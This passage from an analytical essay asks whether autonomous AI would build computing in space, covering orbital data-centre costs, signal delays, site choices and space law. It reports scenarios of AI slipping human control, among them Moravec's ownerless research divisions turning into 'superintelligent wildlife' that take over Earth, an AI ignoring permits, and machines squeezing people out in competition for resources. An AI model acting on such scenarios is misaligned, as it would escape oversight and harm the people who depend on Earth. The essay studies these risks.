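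Old satellites are another problem because they are mostly aluminium, which turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide when they burn up in the atmosphere. Van Berkel describes a simulation by US government scientists in which 10,000 tonnes of material re-entered each year. The simulated particles gathered 10 to 30 km up, mostly away from the tropics, and changed temperatures higher in the atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C. This made the ozone hole that forms each spring less severe, so the effect isn't entirely harmful.

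A million satellites with five-year lives would bring down 300,000 tonnes a year at Musk's figure for their mass, or 1.2 million at 40 kg per kilowatt, which is 30 to 120 times the amount in that simulation. Nobody knows whether the effects would grow in proportion, or how so many particles would affect the chemistry of the ozone layer. It would be sensible to find out before launching the fleet, because the particles could not be collected afterwards.

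### Which of these costs an autonomous AI would face

All these figures are for companies that buy rockets, borrow money and sell computing to people on Earth. An AI that controlled its own factories would face some of the same costs, but several others would shrink or disappear.

The mass per kilowatt would remain, because it comes mainly from the physics of panels and radiators. The price the AI would pay per kilogram is less obvious. A Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane per flight, or about 80 kilowatt-hours of fuel energy for each kilogram of a 200-tonne payload. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a satellite would produce as much energy as its launch used in a little over four months. Energy is therefore a small part of the price, most of which covers rockets, wages, buildings and profit.

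An AI with its own rockets would pay no profit margin, and one with capable robots would pay few wages. But it would still have to use machines that could have built something else. If those machines could make either one rocket or ten solar farms, building the rocket would mean giving up ten solar farms, whatever the price in dollars.

An AI system needs a link to the ground only if it has work to do there. A chess robot whose only goal was to beat other machines could play them in orbit and send nothing down. An assistant that looked after a country's health would need the link as much as any company does. Turyshev finds that the most promising use of computing in orbit is to process data where machines collect it. Such processing would make up a growing share of the work of an AI that already had mines and factories in space.

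The network problem would apply to any AI that trained a large model on separate satellites. But orbital data centres are split into separate satellites mainly because a rocket can carry only so much at once. An AI that could build in space could connect its racks with cables on one large structure, though this would involve the assembly work and extra mass that the Google team wants to avoid. If the AI made its best chips in space, its chips in orbit would also no longer fall behind those on the ground, though the first chips from such a factory would probably be worse than Earth's.

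Independence from people would also make it cheaper to build data centres on Earth. Companies are interested in orbit largely because of delays on the ground while demand is growing fast. Turyshev cites projections that US data centres, which used an average of 20 gigawatts in 2023, will need 37 to 66 gigawatts by 2028. An AI that could ignore permits and neighbours could do so on Earth, where it wouldn't need rockets. If it obeyed the law, it would still face the delays on Earth, and would also need permission to launch. The present commercial case for orbit is therefore a poor guide to what an AI free of human rules would choose.

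Damage to the night sky and the atmosphere would matter to such an AI only if it cared about people or was accountable to them. The damage also depends on the computers being close to Earth. Computers orbiting the Sun would not burn up in the atmosphere, and most would be too far away to see.

An AI that kept growing would eventually have to expand beyond low orbit, where room is limited. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the band of always-sunny orbits could hold terawatts of computing, while people already use about 19 terawatts of energy for all purposes. If a system started from SpaceX's 150 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would reach nearly 5 terawatts in five years.

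## How distance would affect the choice of site

Every place with more room than low orbit is much farther from Earth's factories, computers and customers. Distance makes transport slow and expensive, delays messages, and separates machines that work better close together.

### Why machines gain from having neighbours

Plants need less equipment when they are close enough to share it. Suppose a chip plant needs a certain repair machine one day in ten. Ten plants in the same district could share three of these machines and have enough on about 99 days out of 100, while ten plants on ten different asteroids would need one each. Nearby plants can also share spare parts and specialist suppliers, which is part of the reason firms in the same trade set up near each other. Computers also benefit from being close together, because short cables carry far more data than laser links between satellites.

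As a rough rule, a city with twice the population produces up to 10% more per person. If the full 10% applied everywhere, a site a thousandth the size of Earth's economy would get only 39% as much out of each worker or machine. The rule describes cities, so it is weak evidence about robots on the Moon. AI also removes one reason for clustering, since it could send a copy of its best engineer anywhere by radio, though it couldn't send equipment such as a lithography machine that way.

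### How long a reply takes

No signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 km per second. Suppose a system thinks k times as fast as a person and sends a question over a distance d. While it waits for the reply, it could do as much thinking as a person does in

k × 2d / c

where c is the speed of light. The Moon is 384,400 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 2.56 seconds. For a system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, that is like waiting 2,560 seconds, or 43 minutes.

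| Distance from a site on Earth | One-way delay | Wait for a reply at 1,000 times human speed | At a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other side of Earth, by optical fibre | 0.1 seconds | 3 minutes | 2 days |
| Low orbit, 550 km overhead | 0.002 seconds | 4 seconds | 1 hour |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mercury's orbit | 5–12 minutes | 7–16 days | 19–44 years |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | 14–31 minutes | 20–43 days | 54–117 years |
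| Jupiter | 35–52 minutes | 49–72 days | 133–196 years |

The ranges arise because the planets move. A satellite overhead is closer than another continent, so low orbit hardly counts as distant.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of "ems", software copies of human brains. He gives 1,000 times human speed as typical for them in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. The figure of a million comes from *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, which notes that electronic signals travel over a million times faster than signals in nerves. That figure compares signal speeds, not thinking speeds, and a chatbot that writes 100 tokens a second is only about 30 times as fast as a person talking. The last column is also an extreme case because running a mind a million times faster should cost a million times more, according to Overcoming Bias' *Henson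 On Ems*.

Fast minds would have to be close together to talk easily. Hanson calculates that ems (emulated human minds) running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 km of each other to meet in virtual reality. Light makes that round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second. In an article discussed on Overcoming Bias, Keith Henson imagines minds a million times faster than people, packed into spheres with a radius of 300 metres. Each sphere would hold nearly 30 million minds and use 540 gigawatts, more than ten times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2024.

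Henson would put the spheres in the deep ocean. A litre of seawater flowing through each 20-kilowatt mind every second would carry away its heat and warm by only 5 °C. In space, the same sphere would need about 770 square km of radiator surface at 60 °C and pumps to move coolant to it. Very dense computing is therefore easier to cool under water than in orbit.

Overcoming Bias objects that easy conversation has never determined the size of a society. People shared a culture even when letters took weeks, and the size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) estimates that even a single mind, working at human speed, could be up to 30,000 km across before delays began to slow it down. That would include the Earth and low orbit, but not the Moon. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit would be 30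 km.

Sandberg also describes a way around this limit that the human brain already uses. Low-level parts of the brain handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower high-level parts step in when needed. A system spread across the Solar System could do the same, with fast local computers and an overall plan that changed over hours or days. Delay would still limit how closely the parts could cooperate, though it would not limit their number.

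### Hanson's argument for a late move towards the Sun

Hanson (2020), in *We Colonize The Sun First*, uses clustering to predict when the economy off Earth will outgrow the one on it. Nearly all activity stays on Earth for now, he says, because the gains from clustering are large, people spend only a few per cent of their income on energy and raw materials, and human bodies are fragile. Space will be much easier for human-level robots, which he expects to dominate the economy. Continued growth will eventually exhaust Earth's resources, probably energy before materials, because machines can recycle metal but not energy. The economy will then gather near the Sun, bringing in matter mostly from Mercury.

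This argument depends heavily on energy's share of total costs. If energy is 5% of all costs, a new site with free energy would raise output per dollar by about 5%. By the rule for cities, that would make up for the site's small size only if its economy were already about 70% as large as Earth's. If energy were half of all costs, free energy would double output per dollar, and a site with an economy 1/150 the size of Earth's would break even.

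Energy makes up a somewhat larger share of AI's costs than the few per cent that Hanson gives for the whole economy. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $30,000 new and uses 700 watts, so over five years the chip costs about $8,600 a year per kilowatt. With energy and buildings on the ground included, energy is about 6% of the total cost at a cheap site and 20% at an expensive one. If robots made chips much more cheaply, energy's share would rise. Hanson expects robots with very efficient computers to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware, and at that point there would be a strong reason to choose a sunnier site.

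He thought growth at recent rates would take at least several centuries to exhaust Earth. That is about right for energy use. In *Why Not Space?*, on Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy estimates that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to boiling point in 400 years. Murphy assumes growth of 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, as Vinding explains in *The future of growth*.

But Hanson doesn't expect recent rates to last. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition within the next few centuries, after which the economy would double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. In *The Age of Em*, it doubles every few weeks. After only six and a half more doublings of energy use, waste heat would warm the planet by a degree. If energy use grew as fast as the economy, that would take 20 months if the economy doubled every three months, and about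 half a year if it doubled every month. So nearly all of the centuries in Hanson's forecast would pass before the robots arrived. Anyone who expects capable robots within decades should expect Earth's limits to matter within decades too, unless something else slows growth.

Such fast growth would also favour nearby sites while Earth still had room. The simplest low-energy route to the middle of the asteroid belt takes about 15 months. If machinery on Earth doubled every month, it could multiply about 33,000-fold in that time, and machinery in transit would miss that growth. A three-day trip to the Moon would forgo only about 7%. Once Earth was full, machinery there would stop multiplying, so sending it away would forgo little growth. An economy like this might therefore keep almost everything on Earth until it was close to the limit and then expand outwards very quickly. Anyone planning ahead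 would send small factories early, because diverting a few hundred tonnes of machinery would barely slow growth on Earth and would give the factories time to multiply.

Hanson's last step, the move towards the Sun, is the weakest for machines launched from Earth. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is 6.7 times as strong as at Earth's, so a satellite there could have much smaller solar panels. But it would need as much radiator, and the computers and shielding would weigh the same. In Turyshev's example of an orbital data centre, smaller panels would make the whole satellite only about a quarter to two fifths lighter. The panels would also have to survive the heat, since a dark panel facing the Sun at that distance reaches about 260 °C.

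The Sun is also hard to approach, because a spacecraft speeds up as it falls towards the Sun and then has to brake. From low Earth orbit, a direct flight into an orbit at Mercury's distance requires a change in speed of about 15 km per second, compared with about 10 for the middle of the asteroid belt. NASA's Messenger probe saved propellant by flying past planets on the way, but took six and a half years to reach orbit around Mercury. In that time, an economy that doubled its energy use every year would go from today's level to Earth's heat limit.

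These problems matter less if factories on Mercury build the collectors. Sites close to the Sun also become much more attractive once collectors have taken most of the sunlight near Earth. A swarm there needs less material and has shorter delays, because a signal takes 17 minutes to cross Earth's orbit but only 6 to cross Mercury's. But a few days after his post, Hanson added that the economy might move out to the giant planets first if their fusion fuel turned out to be the cheapest source of energy.

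### Smart's hypothesis that minds turn inward

The futurist John Smart thinks advanced intelligence would move into "inner space" rather than to the Sun or the giant planets. *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation does this, moving into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computing and finally into something like a black hole. Smart sums this up as "our destiny is density" in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021).

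Physics supports the early part of this path. A computer half as wide has half the internal delay, so the speed of light is less of an obstacle at smaller scales, as Centauri Dreams explains. Memory could also become much denser. Sandberg cites an estimate that molecular memory could store about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre, some 100 million times the density of a one-terabyte memory card.

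The end of the path is far more speculative. Smart suggests that black holes might be ideal for computing and for travelling forward in time, which could let civilisations that never met in ordinary space merge. His main support is an analogy with embryos, which develop in much the same way despite random differences. He calls civilisations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare. But embryos develop reliably because natural selection has acted on countless earlier generations, and nobody has evidence of earlier generations of universes. Smart concedes that there is "little science today to prove or disprove" beliefs that machine life is inevitable and more ethical than people. He does offer a test of his hypothesis. If it is right, young civilisations should always stop emitting radio and television signals as they mature.

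Even if most minds turned inward, a few exceptions would be enough to fill space with machines. Leitl (2002) argued against an earlier version of the idea, saying that it needs "magic physics" and that a single culture that didn't leave would spread until it was visible over very large distances. A commenter on *An Optimistic Solution to the Fermi Paradox* makes the same point about exceptions, saying that the visible universe is "still there for the taking". Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now, so Smart's rule would have to hold in all of those galaxies to explain the absence of exceptions. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) still defends the idea, arguing that we can't detect advanced civilisations because they have already gone through a form of transcension.

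In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev argues that a civilisation could keep dense computing at home and also send probes out. He estimates that a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would have 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as a one-gigawatt data centre uses in half a day. Accelerating the probe would take more energy than that, but a civilisation with enormous computers could easily supply it.

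Heat is also a problem for an AI that wants to withdraw and rely on nothing outside itself. Sandberg calculates that a cubic centimetre of molecular computer with 10¹² bits, each switching 10¹⁵ times a second, would produce 2.8 million watts and vaporise. Reversible computing could greatly reduce the heat. Without it, a dense machine has to run slowly or sit inside a large power and cooling system. Density is therefore a good reason to put the computers close together, but not a reason to stop collecting energy from a wide area.

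In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) makes a milder argument that doesn't depend on black holes. He argues that advanced civilisations would stay compact because they are more likely to improve what they have than to spread. Staying compact would suit an AI with a task it can finish. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) expects machine minds to migrate to the cold edge of the galaxy to compute efficiently, but accepts that such explanations depend on how widely advanced societies share the aim of making the best use of resources.

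### Seven sites compared

The table gives the average sunlight on each square metre of panel. In space and on the Moon, the panels turn to face the Sun.

| Site | Sunlight (watts per square metre) | Materials | Cooling | One-way delay to cities on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | 100–150, with months of darkness | Ores, mostly under thick ice | Very cold air | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Sea floor | None | Metal nodules, seawater | Water at a few degrees | A few thousandths of a second near a coast |
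| Low Earth orbit | 850–1,360 | None | Radiators, partly warmed by Earth | 0.002–0.01 seconds |
| Moon | 680, with two weeks of night a month | Metals, silicon, oxygen; little carbon or copper | Radiators, shaded from hot ground by day | 1.3 seconds |
| Asteroid belt | 190 | Iron, carbon, water, platinum-group metals | Radiators | 14–31 minutes |
| Orbit at Mercury's distance | 9,100 | Metals and rock from Mercury | Radiators, well shaded from the Sun | 5–12 minutes |
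| Outer Solar System | 50 at Jupiter, 1.5 at Neptune | Hydrogen, helium, ices, rocky moons | Radiators in very cold surroundings | 35 minutes to over 4 hours |

Antarctica and the sea floor compare well with sites in space. Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2008), forecasts that people will colonise Antarctica and the oceans long before space, because they are less harsh and also have plenty of sunlight and materials. Murphy expects people to mine the ocean floor before asteroids because it is closer and cheaper. Both were writing about people, but machines would also benefit from being close enough to get spare parts by ship. Antarctica's dark winters make it a poor place for solar power, and an international treaty bans mining there. The sea floor has no sunlight, so computers there would need a reactor or a power cable to the surface. Computers at either site would still be subject to Earth's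 heat limit.

Low orbit has nothing to mine. Its main attraction is sunlight, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). The Moon has both sunlight and raw materials, and it is close enough for people or fast software on Earth to direct robots there, although *From Territorial Scale to Distributed Agency* notes that machines on its far side need a relay.

The outer Solar System has plenty of fusion fuel but little sunlight. Its cold surroundings save energy only for computers operating close to the Landauer limit, and moving farther out to save more makes signal delays much longer. Sandberg calculated that a swarm around the Sun would erase the most bits per second if it were about 4,500 times as far out as Earth. A signal would take 52 days to cross it. He considered a swarm that size far too large to be practical because of the delay and the material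 it would need.

### Different work in different places

Delay matters more the more often a computer needs an answer from Earth. At Mercury's distance, a reply can take 23 minutes. A computer there that needed an answer after every second of work would spend 99.9% of its time waiting, unless it had something else to do. If it needed one after every hour of work, it would work 72% of the time, and if it reported once a year, it would lose almost no time to the delay.

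A system searching for a proof could divide the possibilities among millions of computers that rarely needed to communicate, and put them wherever energy was cheapest. A chess robot could do the same with separate games between machines. An assistant that looked after people's health would need computers close to its patients and clinics. The 2.6-second round-trip delay to the Moon would make conversation awkward, but the delay to low orbit would be too short to notice.

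Training a large model requires constant communication among the computers doing it but very little with anything else, so it could happen in one dense cluster far from Earth. The finished model would then have to be sent back. In 2024, NASA's Psyche probe sent data by laser at 25 megabits per second from 226 million km away, slightly farther than Mercury ever gets from Earth. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about a week to send.

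Factories need computers nearby. If a mining robot's drill jammed in the asteroid belt, the robot would have to wait at least 28 minutes for instructions from Earth. Anyone who mined asteroids would therefore have to put some computing power there, even though sunlight can be seven times as strong in low Earth orbit as in the belt. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* predicts a similar pattern for human settlements, with many centres that govern themselves because no capital could direct them in time.

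An AI with several kinds of work would therefore probably build at several sites at different times. Most of its hardware could still end up far from Earth. The number of patients and customers limits how much computing a health assistant needs near them, but a search for proofs and chess games between machines have no such limit.

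## Whether machines in space would be separate from human society

Moving most of an AI's hardware far from Earth would not necessarily separate it from human society. The AI could still work for people on Earth all day, as communications satellites have done since the 1960s.

### Four kinds of separation

Two groups can be separate in at least four ways. The examples in the table show that each can occur without most of the others.

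| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The groups live or operate in different places | Starlink satellites, which serve paying customers under an American licence |
| Economic | They hardly trade with each other | AI agents on Earth that deal mostly with other AI agents |
| Legal | Neither group's laws apply to the other | British residents of nineteenth-century Shanghai, who lived and traded in the city but answered to British courts |
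| Cultural | They share few customs, interests or ideas | The Amish, who pay taxes and sell furniture to their neighbours |

Machines may separate from human society economically before they leave Earth. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter warns that most economic activity could shift to deals between AI agents, with people neither overseeing the deals nor gaining from them. This could happen in ordinary data centres on Earth. With SpaceX's planned satellites, by contrast, the computers would be in orbit while their owner, customers and regulator stayed on Earth.

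### Getting away from the neighbours

Many people object to data centres near their homes, often because of noise, water use or the effect on electricity bills. Compute Forecast's *Tech Wants to Escape Data Center Opposition* (2026) discusses orbit as a way for companies to escape it. It also points out that computers in orbit would still need processors, cooling and a supply chain that can make, deliver and replace their parts.

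A company that moves its infrastructure to orbit still needs chip plants and launch sites, which have neighbours too. It also deals with a national regulator instead of a local planning board, and faces new objectors, as SpaceX did when astronomers opposed its plan. SpaceX got its approval, so the move can be worthwhile. But it separates the infrastructure only physically, and only from the people who lived next to it.

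### Moravec's Exes

Hans Moravec described how physical separation might lead to the other three kinds. In *The Age of Robots*, he imagined that by about 2050 people would no longer work. They would live on taxes from fully automated companies, and only people could vote. The companies' software would contain perhaps the entire body of corporate law, including human rights and competition rules, so that the companies would not try to cheat. It would also require them to act together against any company that broke the law, by refusing to serve it or even by force.

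These companies then expand into space because they need huge research projects to keep inventing things that people will buy, and voters heavily tax large, dangerous plants on Earth. A company sends a small "seed" to an asteroid, where it grows into a research division that can do experiments too dangerous for Earth. The division radios product designs to its parent company and gets back news of what customers want. Moravec thought the Moon might be off limits, especially to anyone who would change its appearance.

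Taxes would push companies off Earth only if they fell on facilities there. Suppose a laboratory costs $1 billion a year to run on Earth and $1.5 billion in the asteroid belt. A tax of more than $500 million a year on each laboratory on Earth would make the move worthwhile. A tax on the finished product would not, because the company would owe it wherever it did the research. The voters in Moravec's scenario could therefore choose how strongly to push companies to leave. He expected them to learn to keep taxes moderate, since communities that taxed too heavily would lose the companies and the revenue.

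In Moravec's scenario, some people have to leave Earth as well. He worried that people who turned themselves into powerful robots might damage the planet, even by accident, because corporate law would not bind them. People on Earth may therefore improve their health, strength and intelligence only within broadly human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up the legal status of a human being, including the vote, the income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get enough money to set up a home in space and complete freedom there. Voters might also let them leave behind a copy of themselves, altered so that it prefers to stay.

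Moravec called these emigrants ex-humans. He called a research division whose parent company has failed an ex-company, and he called both groups "Exes". Ex-humans are free of human law from the start. Ex-companies still have it in their software, but they rarely encounter the situations it covers, and it matters less as they redesign themselves without instructions from voters.

The Exes then form an economy and culture of their own. They trade inventions, skills and whole personalities, and settle most conflicts by compromise or merger. Moravec expected ex-humans to stay decent, partly because a good reputation is valuable to immortals who can remember billions of trading partners. But he wrote that an Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this might happen to most people who stayed on Earth too long before leaving.

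He recognised that all this could threaten Earth, and suggested extending the companies' duty to suppress outlaws into a planetary defence. But he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", which would make the defence hard to keep up. If the Exes started with an economy a thousandth the size of Earth's and doubled it every year, while Earth's doubled every 15 years, they would draw level in under 11 years. After 20 years, their economy would be more than 400 times as large as Earth's.

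Two years later, Moravec gave a bleaker account to the science-fiction writer Charles Platt. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 article for Wired, Platt reports that the trouble begins when a company goes out of business and leaves its research division unsupervised. The result, Moravec said, is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competing machines turn all the local material into more machines and use all the available sunlight. They seldom fight, because fighting wastes energy and a third machine can eat the remains. But they spread towards Earth and eventually want to exploit it too. Moravec doubted that people would survive for long once that happened, although he expected the takeover to be quick and painless.

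Moravec did not think of this as extinction, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. He thought they would be interested enough in their origins to recreate human civilisation in a simulation. Platt also objected that the police provisions were a second set of rules to deal with machines that had broken the first. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable, and said everything would depend on how people designed it. He put the probability of his forecast at 50% or more, but the interview includes no calculation behind the figure.

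In this story, the machines become dangerous when the research division's parent company fails and the division loses its economic and legal ties but keeps its ability to grow. Distance isn't the cause, because the division was just as far from Earth when it still answered to the company.

### Rees's reassuring thought

Martin Rees also expects separation but is much more cheerful about it. Rees (2019), in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, argued that robots will become dominant fastest in space, where this "should worry us less". *Deep space exploration could lead to emergence of new genetically modified humans* quotes the reason he gave in New Scientist, which is that electronic minds in deep space would no longer find Earth "an alluring environment". They would therefore probably leave our descendants undisturbed, a prospect Rees called "a reassuring thought".

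The minds he describes would descend from people. He thinks a few adventurers may have settled on Mars by 2100, beyond the reach of regulators on Earth. Their bodies would be poorly suited to Mars, so they would have a strong reason to redesign themselves, and within a few centuries they could become a new species. Some of their descendants might become fully electronic. They resemble Moravec's ex-humans, except that no one forces them to leave.

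Rees is less reassuring about AI that begins on Earth. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), he worried that a computer with a mind of its own might get into the internet and treat people as an encumbrance. In a 2024 speech, *The Future of Spaceflight*, he said that human survival will depend on ensuring that AI remains "benevolent". His reassurance therefore applies best to minds that develop in space. If an AI began on Earth, nearly everything it used would at first be there too.

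Rees's argument also has a gap, because machines that don't want to live on Earth could still have a use for it, just as people mine places where they wouldn't want to live. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth even if it had the rest of the Solar System. Rees has "zero confidence" that the dominant minds of a few centuries from now will have any emotional resonance with people. If they have none, his reassurance depends entirely on Earth having nothing they want.

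### Bardi's treeline

*The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay that the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI Claude, gives a reason why machines might want little from Earth. It starts from the work of Georgii Gause, a Soviet biologist who studied how species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled aquatic organism, compete for food.

In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause describes putting 20 individuals of each of two species into a tube with five cubic centimetres of salt solution and a fixed amount of bacteria for them to eat. Every day for 25 days, he counted the organisms in a tenth of the liquid and then gave the rest fresh solution and food. He meant the steady supply of food to resemble the steady supply of sunlight that life on Earth depends on.

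*Paramecium caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, according to Macmillan's *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*. Both species ate mainly bacteria. But *P. caudatum* survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which ate mainly yeast. The general rule, which biologists call competitive exclusion, is that two species can't live indefinitely on the same limiting resource in the same way.

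Bardi thinks people and AIs are competing for land, which people need for crops and AIs for solar panels. In the extreme case, panels cover the whole planet and nothing living survives. But he notes that trees, which usually outcompete grass by shading it, stop growing above a certain height on a mountain, while grass still grows there. He expects AIs to have a similar limit, because solar panels work badly in cloudy forests, monsoon regions and the far north. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. AIs would be short of minerals, so they would put their panels where each one produced the most power, in deserts and above all in space. People would keep the temperate and polar regions.

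### How far the comparison holds

Bardi assumes that AIs would win any direct competition because they are more efficient, but the outcomes of Gause's experiments were harder to predict. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found in *The influence of biologically conditioned media* that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but tolerated waste products less well. When Gause paired *P. caudatum* with a different organism, changing the food reversed which one held the other back. A contest between people and machines might likewise depend on circumstances, such as who owned the land at the start.

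Having separate niches also doesn't mean that neither species harms the other. Gause used an equation from the mathematician Vito Volterra in which each species takes up some of the other's room. Applied to people and machines, it gives the growth of the human population, N, as

b × N × (K − N − βM) / K

Here b is the rate at which the population would grow if it had plenty of room, K is the number of people Earth could support without machines, and M is the number of machines. β is how much of one person's room each machine takes up, on average. The population stops changing when

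N = K − βM

If Earth could support ten billion people and each machine took up a thousandth of one person's room, a trillion machines would leave room for nine billion people, and ten trillion would leave room for none. Growing from one trillion to ten trillion takes just over three doublings. Even a very small overlap between what machines and people need could therefore be fatal if the machines became numerous enough, and a large territory in space would allow them to.

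The average amount of land, ore and sunlight that a machine takes from Earth could fall as machines multiply, because machines that are made from Mercury's metal and don't shade the Earth take none. But people are affected by the total that all the machines take, so a boundary between machines and people protects people only if something keeps that total down.

Bardi says chimpanzees and bonobos survived because people had no interest in living in trees. But both species are now endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests for farms, timber and mines.

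Treelines can also move, and many have climbed as the climate has warmed. Bardi's treeline would move if solar panels became cheaper. A panel in Britain gets a little over half as much sunlight as one at a sunny desert site, so if panels became 45% cheaper, a British panel would produce as much power per dollar as a desert panel did before. Bardi could reply that minerals are scarce, rather than money or land, so each panel should still go to the best site. That is a fair point about where to put the panels, and a satellite can generate as much energy as its launch used within months. But a shortage of minerals would also make Earth's ores more attractive.

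Bardi accepts this. He expects AIs to mine whatever people have left in the ground and to keep some panels near the equator. The people on the other side of the treeline would get their metal by recycling the ruins of today's cities, and their electricity from wind and underground heat. There would be fewer of them, and they would not travel into space. AIs might still want organic compounds that living cells make best, which would give them a reason to keep the climate stable. This future is peaceful, but people would have much less material to use than they do now.

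### Two economies that drift apart

The forum post *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* focuses on trade, rather than on land and sunlight as Bardi does. It predicts that human and machine economies would separate until they hardly affected each other. A superintelligence would do business too fast for people to take part, use resources that people don't value much, and gain less and less from human markets. Its computers would move to orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids. People would return to farming, crafts and caring for one another, and to their descendants it might seem as if superintelligence had never happened. The post warns that trying to keep a superintelligence inside the human economy would create the competition for resources that people fear.

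In economics, an equilibrium is a state that nobody involved has a reason to change. Separation would be an equilibrium only if a superintelligence gained nothing by taking more from Earth, which the post doesn't show. It offers made-up resources such as "hyperwaffles" as examples of what a superintelligence might want, on the grounds that people couldn't understand the real ones. But whatever a superintelligence wanted, its computers would still need energy and matter.

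Readers raised this and other objections. One pointed out that Earth's resources are easier to reach than those in space for anyone starting from Earth. Another asked why people would survive while the superintelligence was still working out what it needed, since it might block out the Sun for years to increase its computing power. The writer replied that Earth has only 0.0003% of the Solar System's mass, but conceded that the transition would be "extremely dangerous" and that it would be best not to build a superintelligence.

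The writer also said that separation would fail if the superintelligence ran short of resources before it had developed alternatives, needed something that only people have, or had a goal that required things people value. An early shortage seems likely, because an AI built on Earth has to use Earth's resources until it has factories elsewhere.

### Customers and suppliers

An AI in space could remain tied to Earth through trade. In Moravec's scenario, companies earn most of their income from human customers, so their research divisions keep in touch with Earth. A lunar factory that makes 95% of its own mass would still need a steady supply of parts from Earth, mainly electronics.

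If an AI sells to people only to pay for chips, it has no reason to keep selling once it can make its own. But if its goal is to earn money for its owners or to look after people's health, it would keep dealing with people even if it became self-sufficient.

Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose machines need one hour to make either a chip or a gram of some enzyme, while people need 100 hours for the chip and ten for the enzyme. If people sell the enzyme for half a chip per gram, the machines get each gram for half an hour of work instead of an hour, and people get a chip for 20 hours of work instead of 100. But if shipping a gram takes the machines more than half an hour of work, they are better off making it themselves. Distance therefore reduces the number of goods worth trading. Designs and software can be sent by radio, so people and machines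 could keep trading them for longer.

This trade might matter far more to people than to the machines. If the human economy were a thousandth the size of the machine economy, and people exported a tenth of what they produced, their exports would equal only one ten-thousandth of the machines' output. The example assumes that the machines would buy goods from people rather than seize them.

Complete economic separation would be a disaster for people who had come to rely on machines. In Moravec's scenario, people live on taxes from automated companies. If half of the taxed plants left Earth, voters would have to double the tax on the rest to raise the same amount, which would drive more plants away. The craft economy described in the forum post would suit people only if they could still feed and house themselves without the machines.

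### What space law covers

More than 110 countries, including all the major space powers, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need the state's authorisation and "continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction and control over any launched object on its register, and over the people aboard. A state that launches an object is also liable for damage the object does to other countries. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor came down over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada C$3 million.

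An orbital data centre launched from Earth is therefore not legally separate from human society. A satellite on the American register, for example, remains under American jurisdiction. The same rule would cover the ship that took Rees's settlers to Mars and everyone aboard it, so his remark about regulators concerns enforcement more than law. Moravec's Exes are hard to reconcile with the treaty, because a country that released them from its own laws might still be responsible to other countries for what they did.

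Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty is harder to apply to machines made in space, because its jurisdiction rule covers an "object launched into outer space". If a company launched a self-replicating factory that doubled in mass every year, rockets would have carried less than 0.1% of the machinery that existed after ten years. The treaty does not make clear which state, if any, should register the rest.

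Other rules partly close the gap. The same article protects the ownership of objects "constructed on a celestial body" and of their component parts, although its drafters may have been thinking of bases assembled from parts brought from Earth. Since 2015, American law has also let citizens and companies own the material they extract from asteroids, so a company would own the metal its factory made into new machines. Any machine containing chips from Earth would also have some parts that had been launched.

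Article VI fits better because it applies to activities, whatever equipment they use. A company that runs a growing factory on an asteroid is active in space, so its state has to authorise and supervise it. But one authorisation might cover a factory and any number of copies. A regulator could prevent this by capping the number, as the FCC did for SpaceX's satellites.

Moravec's abandoned research division would also have a legal owner. When a company fails, its property normally goes to its creditors, a buyer or the state, and the country that authorised the work remains responsible even if the company is bankrupt. The treaty has no category for a system that nobody owns. Such a system would not be a government, and courts don't generally treat an AI as a legal person.

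Even where the law is clear, a state enforces it mainly through the owner's ties to Earth. It can fine the owner, seize property on Earth, refuse permission to launch, or stop shipments of parts. These measures would work against any company that sold to people or bought its chips on Earth, but not against a factory that needed nothing from Earth and had no owner there, even if the treaty still held a state responsible for it.

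## Whether an AI with access to space would leave Earth alone

Neither trade nor law would restrain a system that had its own factories in space and needed nothing from Earth. How it treated Earth would depend on what it could gain from the planet and whether it cared about anyone living there. Before it reached that stage, though, it would need Earth's land, power, water and metal, as people do.

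### Competition before any move

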